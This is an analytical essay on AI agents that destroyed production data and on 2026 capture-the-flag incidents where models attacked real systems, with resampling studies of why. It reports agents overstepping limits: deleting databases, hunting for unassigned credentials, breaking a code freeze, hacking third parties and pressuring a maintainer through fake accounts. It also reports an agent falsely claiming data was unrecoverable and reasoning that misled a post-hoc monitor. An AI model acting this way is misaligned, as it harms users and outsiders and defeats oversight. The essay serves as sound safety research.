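PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the hosting company.

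To do so, the agent looked for a credential and found an API token, a key for sending commands to Railway, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web domains. The agent sent one request with the token and the volume's ID, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database.

When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is generated text and may not be accurate, but it is consistent with the agent's actions. An agent that knew the volume held a production database would have had little apparent reason to wipe it to fix a credential problem in staging. The agent may also never have considered whether the deletion would affect production, just as Dennett's robot did not consider that moving its wagon would also move the bomb on it.

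Neither Crane nor Railway explains why the agent had the production volume's ID during a staging task. If staging and production shared one volume, the agent was wrong about the reach of its action. If they had separate volumes and the agent picked the wrong one, it was wrong about the volume's identity.

The two accounts also conflict over whether customers can limit a Railway token's access. Crane says that every Railway token has full power over an account and that customers can't limit it to one environment or resource. In Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover only one workspace or project, and says that customers can limit project tokens to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account.

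Crane was probably wrong that Railway had no narrower tokens, since Railway is the better source on what it offers. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access, which supports Crane's complaint about the lack of warning.

A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. The workspace and project tokens on Abdelwahab's list are limited in where they work, but apparently not in which operations they allow. If PocketOS needed the token for its production domains, a token limited to production could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

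### Commands that cover more than intended

An agent can also misjudge how much a command will affect because of misplaced quotation marks. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a Cursor agent moved some files and then tried to delete the empty folder they came from. It wrapped the delete command in several layers of quotation marks, and Windows parsed the result as a command to delete everything on the C: drive. The user lost about 200 GB and had to reinstall Windows. Afterwards, the agent noted the error in its reasoning and added that it had moved the files successfully.

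*Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows* describes a similar accident with a Codex agent, which apparently emptied its whole workspace while trying to delete a small temporary folder. The command had passed through two Windows command-line programs, and the user suspects that the folder's name was dropped in the process. Both agents seem to have known which folder they wanted to delete but were wrong about what command Windows would end up running.

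### The Terraform deletion, command by command

The best-documented case is the loss of a course platform on February 26, 2026. The developer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, gives a full timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and an interview in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* adds some details. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering, and was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

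The agent worked with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file.

1. **`terraform plan`** lists the changes Terraform would make. Grigorev had a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing infrastructure, and planned to create about a hundred resources instead of five or six.
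2. **`terraform apply`** makes the changes. Grigorev had turned off the agent's permission checks, so the command was already running while he was still taking in the list. He stopped it partway, which left some duplicate resources.
3. **Deletions through AWS's own command line.** Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, leave production alone and show him a list first.
4. **Unpacking an archive.** Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from the old laptop and pointed it out to the agent, which was supposed to use it for comparison. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
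5. **`terraform destroy`** deletes everything in the state file. The agent had trouble deleting some of the duplicates, and proposed this command because Terraform had created them. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead. It deleted the course platform's database, network and servers.

The agent gave its reason for the last step before acting, so the stated reason is better evidence than a confession made afterward. Its reasoning would have been sound before step 4, when the state file covered only the new resources. The command doesn't name what it will delete, so after step 4 the same command applied to a different set of resources.

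Grigorev teaches Terraform and says he would never have unpacked the production state and then run `destroy` by hand, because he knows what that does. But he didn't know the agent had unpacked it. The agent had made the swap itself, so that information was presumably still in its context, but it apparently didn't connect the swap with the command.

The agent had also recommended earlier that the new website's infrastructure be kept separate from the course platform's, which would have put the two in different state files. Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

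### Backups that depended on the original

Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS backed up the database every night. But he hadn't known that deleting the database would also delete its backups. AWS had kept another copy that customers couldn't see, and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion. In this case, it was the person who wrongly believed the deletion could be reversed, because he thought the backups were independent of the database.

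Crane was similarly surprised. Railway's documentation said that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings. According to Abdelwahab, however, Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane announced on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Accounts that stop at Crane's first post therefore overstate the loss.

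Whether customers could undo a deletion at Railway also depended on how they made it. A volume deleted on Railway's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, whereas a request like the agent's took effect immediately. An agent that applied the website's rule to its own request would have wrongly believed that the deletion could be undone. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both methods.

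In the Replit case, the agent was too pessimistic about recovering deleted data. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent in July 2025 when it deleted his production database. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* quotes Lemkin as saying that the agent told him a rollback to an earlier version was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later found that the rollback worked.

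A false statement like this can make the damage worse if the user believes it and gives up on recovering the data. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that with more experience he would have challenged what the agent told him about the deletion. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* repeated the claim, reporting that Replit had no rollback feature and that everything was lost.

It is less clear why the Replit agent deleted the database. Hackaday reports that it ran a "database push", a command that normally updates a database's structure to match the code. The agent may have expected a small update. But Lemkin had declared a code freeze, and the project's instruction file included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Even a small update would have broken these rules, so a false belief about the command can't be the whole explanation.

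### Agent error or careless access

Many engineers blame these incidents mainly on excessive permissions, shared credentials and poor backups. They argue that every agent and person will eventually run a wrong command, so a system in which one such command can destroy a business is badly designed.

Grigorev largely agrees. He calls the incident his own fault and says the real problem was that the agent could reach production at all. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026) was harsher, arguing that Terraform separates planning from applying so that somebody can read the plan first, and that it makes no difference whether a person or an agent types the commands.

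Antipov likewise faults the July 2026 developer's setup, which had no isolation, restricted roles or manual approval. The Daily WTF, a website about programming blunders, criticizes both Railway's unrestricted tokens and PocketOS's decision to store one with its code. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, arguing that written rules are only advisory for a model and that the systems it connects to must enforce them. Everyone in the PocketOS dispute has a stake in who is blamed, but both Crane and Railway accept that the token had far more permissions than it needed.

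This explanation fits some of the incidents much better than others.

| Incident | Would tighter access have prevented it? | Would a separate backup have limited the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Yes, with a separate setup for the new site | Yes, and AWS's hidden copy did |
| PocketOS | Yes, if the agent couldn't get at a production token | Yes, and Railway's did |
| Website database, July 2026 | Yes, with a test database | Yes, and backups partly did |
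| Replit | Probably, if the platform had enforced the freeze | Yes, and the rollback did |
| C: drive | Mostly, by confining the agent to the folders it needed | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Probably not | Yes |
| 883 photos | No | Yes |

The user with the 883 photos wanted the agent to rename exactly those files, so any agent with enough access to do the job also had enough to ruin it. Only a correct script or a backup would have helped. Gemini CLI likewise needed enough access to move the files it lost.

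For the database incidents, changing the agent's access is more practical. Suppose an agent makes a destructive mistake in one job out of 10,000, and its credentials let it reach data worth $1 million. The expected loss is $100 per job. If the agent can reach only a test copy that costs $1,000 to rebuild, the expected loss falls to 10 cents, even though the agent makes mistakes just as often.

People often give agents wide access because it saves time. Fortune (2026) notes that Claude Code lets users decide which actions need their permission, and that some prefer to let the agent make more decisions alone. Blocking particular commands protects production less than keeping the agent away from it. Grigorev recalls a post about a Codex agent that wasn't allowed to use the usual delete command, so it wrote a Python script that did the same thing.

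The explanations are compatible, because poor access design explains why a mistake did so much damage and a false belief explains why the agent made it. The PocketOS agent's behavior needs further explanation, since it searched for a credential it hadn't been given and deleted something it hadn't been asked to delete. Some tasks also require changing production systems. An agent that updates the structure of a live database needs access to that database, so its owner depends on the agent being right about what each command will do.

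## Would a correct belief have stopped the agent?

Most of the agents that deleted files and databases were wrong about something specific, so better information looks like the obvious remedy. The reasoning behind it is short:

1. The agent acted on a false belief about its environment.
2. With the true belief, it would have refrained.
3. So an accurate environment model is enough to prevent the harm.

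The file and database accidents strongly support the first step. They provide little evidence about the second, because each happened once and we can't see what the agent would have done with a correct belief. The best test comes from cybersecurity exercises in 2026, in which AI models broke into real systems that they often described as simulated. Researchers later studied these runs by resampling. They reran a model from a chosen point in the recorded run, often after editing the evidence, to see whether its behavior changed.

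### Four break-ins during tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The prompts also didn't say which systems were in scope.

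- Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its fictional target by publishing a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find its flag and attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs.
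- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It went looking for the target and broke into an unrelated company's system.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the exercise, but a fault in the harness prevented this, and it ended up in a third party's machine. It tried to give up seven more times along the way.

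Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google have attacked real systems in similar incidents.

### Anthropic's first explanation and its correction

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), was close to the three-step argument. It calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts had told the models that they were offline, so the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulations. The research model's behavior seemed to confirm this account, because it stopped its attack after realizing that the target was real.

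Some of the July evidence already suggested that a correct belief might not stop an agent. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed the concern, partly because it mistook the systems' correct date of 2026 for a sign of staging.

On September 9 Anthropic withdrew the explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means the model reads evidence selectively in ways that justify continuing the task. Recklessness, which is close to goal fixation, is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

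### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident, in isolation, to separate instances of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as part of a simulation 72% of the time and didn't address the question in the other 27%.

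This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The separate instances hadn't read the prompt, which described the environment as a simulation. A good simulation looks real, so a model that trusts its prompt should discount realistic details. But it shouldn't discount them forever. Suppose the prompt justified putting the chance of a real environment at only 1%, and each clue was 1.5 times as likely in a real environment as in a simulated one. After 20 independent clues, the odds would be:

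(0.01 / 0.99) × 1.5²⁰ ≈ 34 to 1

That is a 97% chance that the environment is real. Actual clues aren't independent, since a simulation that can copy one website can probably copy another. But the run lasted more than 1,800 actions, and some of them, such as searching for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, are hard to explain as part of any exercise.

Mythos 5's answers also became less accurate as the run went on. The researchers paused the recording at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, around 15% by action 250, and close to zero when it published the package at around action 1,400. Its answers were therefore most often right at about the time it chose its plan, and it chose the plan anyway.

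When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it had estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

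In the rough formula, an agent unsure whether a system is real acts when *w* > *q* × *D*, where *w* is the value it places on the task, *q* is the probability it assigns to the system being real, and *D* is the damage if the system is real. Suppose *w* is 1 and *D* is 40. If *q* is 5%, the expected damage is 2, so the agent should stop. If *q* is 2%, the expected damage is 0.8, so the agent proceeds. Lowering *q* has the same effect as caring less about the damage, and Mythos 5 lowered it without learning anything new about the target.

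The answers also depended on the audience. The share that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers presented their question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. New evidence about the target can't explain that increase.

Biased reasoning can also mislead monitors. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reviews runs after they end, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left the actions and outputs, the system flagged about half.

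### What changed its words and what changed its actions

To test how a more accurate view of the environment would have affected the model's behavior, Anthropic replayed five turns of the run from action 58, when the model was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the package plan. The researchers edited the preceding output to make the environment look more real or more fake, for example by changing security certificate details.

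At action 67, evidence that the target was real increased how often the model wrote that it might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. But the model acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, whichever evidence it saw. At action 58, that rate stayed between roughly 74% and 89%. In one replay, the model wrote that the registry "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

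Mythos 5 could mention that the target might be real without believing that it was. When the researchers asked at the end of these replays whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it said they might in only 17% of its answers after real-looking evidence, compared with 10% at baseline, and the error bars overlap. The added evidence may have changed what the model wrote much more than it changed its estimate of whether the target was real, so these results don't show that it believed the target was real and didn't care.

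In a blunter edit, the researchers added one line to the latest output, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line added, the model never tried to upload the package by its original route, which is evidence that it wasn't simply indifferent to whether the host was real. However, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated registry to upload the package to instead. This would be fine if the model could reliably tell a simulated registry from a real one, but it had already failed to do so.

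These results suggest that Mythos 5 responded to the truth only when it was almost certain of it, which is a reckless threshold. If an agent stops only once *q* passes 95%, then by the formula its *w* is about 95% of *D*, so it treats finishing an exercise as nearly as important as not harming a stranger's systems.

### Reminders that wear off

In another experiment, the researchers replayed the run from points near the agent's harmful actions and inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

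| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

This reminder was still in the prompt three turns later, unlike a rule that a summary drops during compaction, but the model increasingly acted as if it weren't there. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. It found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents, and suspects that momentum also contributed to the biased reading of evidence.

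For the three-step argument, this means a correct belief doesn't always have the same effect. An owner could tell an agent exactly what it needs to know, and the agent could still go wrong a minute later.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 usually had a different false belief, that it was authorized to access the target's system. During the attack, it answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether the target was a real operating company, and 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorized to access the system. It generally thought the organizers had probably arranged for the company to take part, because it could reach the company's site from the exercise and the name matched.

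The researchers therefore tried two kinds of edit and measured the share of replays in which the model touched the real system at all.

| What the researchers added | Any contact | More than reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

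Information about permission had a large effect on the agent's behavior, but making the company look more real had little, since the agent already thought it was real. These results support the false-belief explanation fairly well, as long as the agent's model of its environment includes who has agreed to what as well as which systems exist.

However, the model could have worked out from the information it already had that it wasn't authorized. It went on attacking without considering this, so its error wasn't innocent. In replays of key moments, its reasoning questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it didn't.

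### The model that stopped

The research model did much more checking. After losing its target, it used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real, and decided that it was in a sealed replica. Some of its evidence was mixed, such as a few replies that came back implausibly fast. But a separate instance of the model judged 66% of the same evidence to be real, compared with only 31% in the original reasoning. When the researchers replayed this period, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

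Much later, the model recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July this was Anthropic's main reason for optimism, but resampling made the decision to stop look more like luck. The model backed off in only 5.5% of replays that started from that moment and ran for up to ten actions.

The model might still have stopped eventually. If every ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of including a stop, the model would need a little over 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If the decisions depend on one another, as they would if the model had settled on one explanation of its environment, it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

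The edits at this point come nearest to inserting a belief directly. The research model never backed off when a made-up company name replaced the real one. When the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it backed off every time. So the model seems to refrain when it accepts that the target is real, but it rarely accepted this from the evidence in front of it. The planted statement may also have worked partly by drawing attention to whether the situation was real, since even a neutral sentence raised the rate of backing off to 14%.

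The model's predictions were a poor guide to its behavior. When asked whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those 225, it then continued the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by limiting what it would do. An agent's statement that it would stop if it knew the target was real provides little assurance if the agent also decides what evidence is enough to establish that.

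In another experiment, the researchers changed the pressure to finish instead of the evidence. They told the model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. When they replayed the run from the point where the model lost its target, it quit within four turns every time. When they replayed it from the later period of checking, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time. The early Opus 4.6 had also looked for a way to quit like this, but its harness didn't provide one that worked.

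### Newer models and the role of training

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates would probably be lower in ordinary tests, because in this exercise another model acted as an auditor and tried to bring out bad behavior.

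In every harmful run, Mythos 5 described the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of them, it called the whole environment simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but claimed that the people were bots or actors. A false belief may be necessary for the harm, or a model that is going to attack may come up with a suitable belief first. The runs don't show which explanation is correct, and the model was right when it called the environment simulated.

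The newer models concluded less often that the environment was fake, and when they did, they were still less likely than Mythos 5 to do serious harm. Models with the same stated belief behaved differently, so something besides belief affected their behavior.

Anthropic looked for the cause in its training and found no single one. Many training tasks use mock websites, which may teach models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model correctly judged that the site was fake and used this to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior. But this became rarer during training, so the training process doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently.

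A decision about which tasks to include in training looks more important. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without a set of tasks that reward a model for accepting that it is blocked. Employees found that version more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. It later took a checkpoint from midway through training that averaged about 5.2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, and trained it further with a broader set of such tasks. The average fell to about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Training for restraint therefore seems to have improved how the model interpreted evidence, although the training contained no facts about the test environments.

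### The UK replays

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that public versions usually have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

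AISI was more cautious than Anthropic had been in July about what the model believed. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI's researchers weren't yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

In October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reported a more demanding test of whether the truth would have stopped Mythos 5 (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They took the run at the point where the model was about to submit the code and had the harness compact the run so far into a summary. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas" for people, and then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the model was on the live internet, that the attack would affect real people, that the maintainer was outside the authorized targets, and even that this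 route wouldn't lead to the flag. The model then continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tool results.

With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 kept attacking in all 25 replays. "Attacking" includes preparing an attack, so not every replay ended with an attempt to deliver the code. When the researchers asked it directly, however, about four clarifications were enough on average for it to say more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope.

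Several other models, including Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that this would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it more often raised the possibility in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test.

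The gap doesn't prove that the attacking model knew it was doing harm. The model gave its answers in separate branches of the run, where it was asked about the harm. In the other branches nobody asked, and only 11 to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about real harm. Some of these agents may have failed as Dennett's first robot did, by never considering whether their actions would do harm.

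Forgetting to ask can't be the whole explanation for Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned it after every turn of the replays with 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, though its evidence mostly pointed the other way. A grader model that saw only the tool calls and results judged that they counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs and supported a link in one.

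Many of the agent's reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated were plainly bad. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for Claude, which the agent took as a sign that an AI ran the project. Plenty of human programmers use such files. Another was that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid justification, all of which favored the belief that the maintainer was simulated.

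In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it didn't, it most often cited a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried in 1% of runs or fewer, and mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. They also suspected that the scenario was a test of alignment much more often than Mythos 5 did, so they may have behaved better partly because they thought they were being observed.

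### Why one line worked and sixteen clarifications didn't

Anthropic's single line ended the original attack, whereas AISI's much fuller information made no measurable difference. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Anthropic's line | AISI's clarifications |
|---|---|---|
| Position | In the latest tool output | Spread through a long summary |
| Length of replay | Five turns | Up to 50 turns |
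| Stage of the attack | Before the model committed to it | After a first attempt on the maintainer |
| Competing text | The model's earlier reasoning | A ranked list of next steps that still included the attack |
| What counted as continuing | Uploading by the original route | Attacking, trying to or preparing to |

Length alone could account for a large difference. If a model has a 5% chance of returning to the attack on any turn, the chance that it does so at least once is 23% over five turns and 92% over 50. Position probably matters as well, given how quickly the scope reminders wore off.

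But another condition in the UK experiment shows that neither can be the main explanation. The researchers kept the 16 clarifications and the 50-turn budget, but added a final section to the summary, headed with an instruction not to attack. The number of replays in which Mythos 5 kept attacking fell from 25 to 3. Putting the new section last may have helped, but it was still up to 50 turns away from the model's later actions.

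The most likely explanation is the list of next steps. Mythos 5 had clarifications that the attack was wrong, but the same summary still recommended it. The model could have followed the plan without weighing the facts against it, or used the plan to justify continuing if it was already inclined to do so. The explicit prohibition largely resolved the contradiction. Anthropic's line also left little room for interpretation because it bluntly described the system the model was about to use.

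One could test this by keeping the 16 clarifications and deleting the attack from the list. If Mythos 5 then stopped, the conflict with the plan was the cause. Moving the clarifications into the latest tool output would show how much their position mattered. Mythos 5 ignored even the prohibition in three of 25 replays, so no arrangement of the summary is likely to bring the rate to zero.

### How reliable the methods are

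Resampling is the strongest of these methods because it changes one thing and observes behavior, without relying on the model to explain itself. However, the replays start partway through a run, so some of the misbehavior may just be a continuation of what the model had already done. Another model makes up the tool results, which may not match what the real systems would have returned. When researchers put a newer model into an older one's run, as Anthropic did with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, they learn how it reacts to decisions it might never have made itself.

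Both teams also used language models to sort thousands of outputs into categories such as "acknowledges real harm". Anthropic's researchers read flagged outputs but couldn't check them all. If a grader is too strict, it should be about equally strict in every condition, so the change from 11% to 88% is more trustworthy than either number alone. This reasoning doesn't apply to the 5.5% and 82% figures.

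Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, might show what it believed without asking it. Anthropic used one that describes this activity in text. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, the tool's description suggested that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. A second tool looks for internal activity typical of particular words. It found activity typical of words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

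These signals are small, and the tools that produced them can be wrong. The paragraph descriptions are generated text and can be made up. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" also has an innocent reading, since it fits any model that is writing out an argument for its view, sincerely or not. The findings are only weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express, which is how Anthropic treats them.

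The models in these exercises were told to attack something, and Anthropic thinks the same behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. Its other tests give some reason to doubt this. Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment in about 59% of simulated coding and data tasks that it couldn't finish otherwise. Opus 5 did this in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### Four cases and how to tell them apart

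The incidents show that "the agent had a false belief" can describe quite different faults.

| Case | What is wrong | What should change the agent's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | It lacks a fact | The fact, in any clear form |
| Indifference | It has the fact and gives the damage too little weight | A firm prohibition, a block or different priorities |
| Belief bent by the goal | It reads the evidence in the task's favor | A fact it can't explain away, or less pressure to finish |
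| False belief about permission | It thinks somebody has allowed the action | A clear statement that nobody has |

The three-step argument is sound when the agent is ignorant. It is also sound when the agent is mistaken about permission, if its model of the environment includes people's consent. The agent that lost 883 photos was probably just ignorant, since nothing it had seen contradicted its script. Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of an agent wrongly believing it had permission. Mythos 5 and the research model mostly fit the case of bent belief, though Mythos 5's behavior in the UK replays is hard to distinguish from indifference.

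Replaying the same moment with different edits can distinguish most of these cases. Researchers would first state the relevant fact unmistakably, right before the action. An ignorant agent stops, and an agent with a distorted belief may stop too, while an indifferent agent acknowledges the fact and continues. Researchers would then show the original evidence to a separate instance that has no task to finish. If that instance makes the same mistake, the evidence was misleading and the original agent was ignorant. If it answers correctly, the task or the earlier run distorted the original agent's reading.

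A test for mistaken beliefs about permission would compare telling the agent that the system is real with telling it that it may not touch the system. An agent that stops only when given the second statement may have misunderstood its permission, or it may be indifferent but obey orders. Asking the agent beforehand whether it has permission helps distinguish these two cases. Opus 4.7 usually said it had permission, whereas Mythos 5 said the attack was out of scope and attacked anyway.

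This evidence doesn't quite prove that the goal distorts the model's beliefs. Mythos 5 erred only by judging real systems to be simulated, which suited its task, but a model trained largely on mock websites might do that on any task. A better test would reverse the incentive by asking the model to report a security flaw to the owners of any real systems it finds and to ignore practice copies. It could then finish the task only by concluding that a system is real. If it still tended to call systems simulated, the cause would be a habit from training, but if it started mistaking practice copies for real systems, its beliefs would be following the goal.

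## Informing an agent at the moment it acts

Several methods give an agent information about its environment, or check what it believes, during a task and without retraining the language model. They range from written descriptions of tools to dry runs, which preview what a command would change without changing it. These methods work best when the agent only lacks information. An agent that interprets evidence to suit its goal can do the same with these facts, as Mythos 5 did when it kept attacking after 16 clarifications. Backups and confirmation requests can limit the damage when the agent's beliefs stay wrong.

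### Tool documentation

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A server, the program that offers the tools, sends the model a name, a description and a list of inputs for each tool. The model doesn't see the tool's code. A good description can correct a false belief about what an action does, for example by specifying that a reset removes the mail setup on one machine but doesn't delete the messages stored by the provider.

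Many tool descriptions are wrong or missing. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools. They found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools, and another 11.3% had no description. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects. One tool that was only supposed to save a file also changed the file's permissions. Another was supposed to ask for the user's approval before submitting an order to an exchange, but its code submitted the order directly. A careful agent might choose that tool because it expects the user to be able to reject the order.

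Even an accurate tool description can omit the effect that matters. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) studied the 128 functions in a widely used test of tool calling and found that none of the descriptions mentioned that a call deletes, sends or pays for something. Adding this information made no measurable difference to any of the eight models they tried. But it covered only the general type of effect, and a model can probably guess that a function called delete_message deletes a message. The false beliefs behind the database accidents concerned more specific facts, such as which database an address pointed to.

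The position of a warning may matter as much as its content. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, had models play a game in which they could read records and then travel back in time to change an event. They could not change anything they had read about, so reading the wrong record could ruin the game. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 28%, 39% and 56% of games. A general reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes. Attaching the same reminder to every record cut the rates to 3%, 6% and 1%, although the reminder didn't identify the harmful record. Warnings in each tool's description might therefore work better than one warning at the start of the prompt, but Zhang didn't test this, and Kovalenko and Redchych's result is evidence against it.

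### Agents that improve the documentation

An agent can also learn what a tool does by trying it. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolObserver, a system in which an agent attempts tasks with badly documented tools. An editor model then reads the record of these attempts and rewrites the tool descriptions, and the agent tries again.

This worked well on simple tasks. When GPT-5 had the tools' descriptions but not their inputs, it completed none of them. With ToolObserver's rewritten documentation, it completed 86%, compared with 95% with perfect documentation. In a harder test, the agent had to choose among four undocumented chess engines, each specialized in one phase of the game. It picked the best engine 40.1% of the time, up from 23.5%, but perfect documentation would have raised this to 64.4%.

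Learning what a tool does by running it is safe for a chess engine, but not for a command that resets someone's only mail setup. ToolObserver also learns from what the tools return, so it can miss a side effect that doesn't show up in the output.

Better documentation helps only if the agent reads it. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) reports that coding agents turned to documentation first in only 5.4% of 2,034 episodes in which something had failed. The kind of documentation may also matter. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that pages organized around tasks helped agents, while reference documentation written for people could mislead them.

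### Instruction files and records of who is affected

Harnesses put project instruction files into the prompt, so the agent doesn't have to look for them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files on programming tasks. The files didn't significantly raise the success rate, and they increased costs by over 20% on average. Agents followed the instructions in the files, but general overviews of the project didn't help them.

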